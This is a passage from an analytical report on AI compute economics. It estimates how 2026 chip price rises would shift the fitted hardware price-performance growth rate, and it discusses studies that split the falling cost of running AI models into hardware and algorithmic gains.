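The next table shows how the fitted rate would change if the series included all four quarters of 2026. In one column, the chips that companies buy keep improving along the 49 percent trend, apart from the effect of the price rise. In the other, companies buy the same mix of chips as they did at the end of 2025. Price rises are adjusted for inflation and apply to the whole year.

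| Chip prices in 2026 | Fitted growth if chips keep improving, percent a year | Fitted growth with the late-2025 mix, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49 | 41 |
| 10 percent higher | 45 | 38 |
| 20 percent higher | 42 | 34 |
| 50 percent higher | 33 | 26 |

If chips keep improving, a moderate price rise would leave the rate inside Epoch AI's current 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, but a 50 percent rise would push it outside. The long trends are much less sensitive to price rises. If Del Sozzo and colleagues added five chips from 2026, each priced 20 percent above the trend, their 16-bit rate would fall by about half a percentage point.

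Rental prices could move differently from purchase prices, because a cloud company can raise the hourly rate on chips it bought years ago. If a dataset used current rental prices to fill in missing purchase prices, that increase would appear as a fall in the old chips' price-performance, even though their owners paid nothing extra.

### The price of running AI models

The price of running an AI model falls much faster than the price of the hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues found factors of 10 to 1,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their slower rate to denser data, with nearly ten times as many models per test, to a start date of April 2024, after a possible burst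 of early price cuts, and to counting the extra text that newer models generate before answering. Denser data alone would make the estimate more precise, but would lower it only if the earlier, smaller sample happened to overstate the decline. The price of running a model also reflects better algorithms and the profit margins of the companies that run the models, so it does not measure hardware cost alone. To isolate the algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues divide the trend for models that anyone can download and run by Epoch AI's estimate of hardware progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the two parts at about 1.3-fold a year for hardware and 3.22-fold for algorithms on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for the algorithms. If hardware improved 1.41-fold a year, as the 16-bit rate of Del Sozzo and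 colleagues implies, the algorithmic part would shrink to 2.97, a small change compared with that interval.
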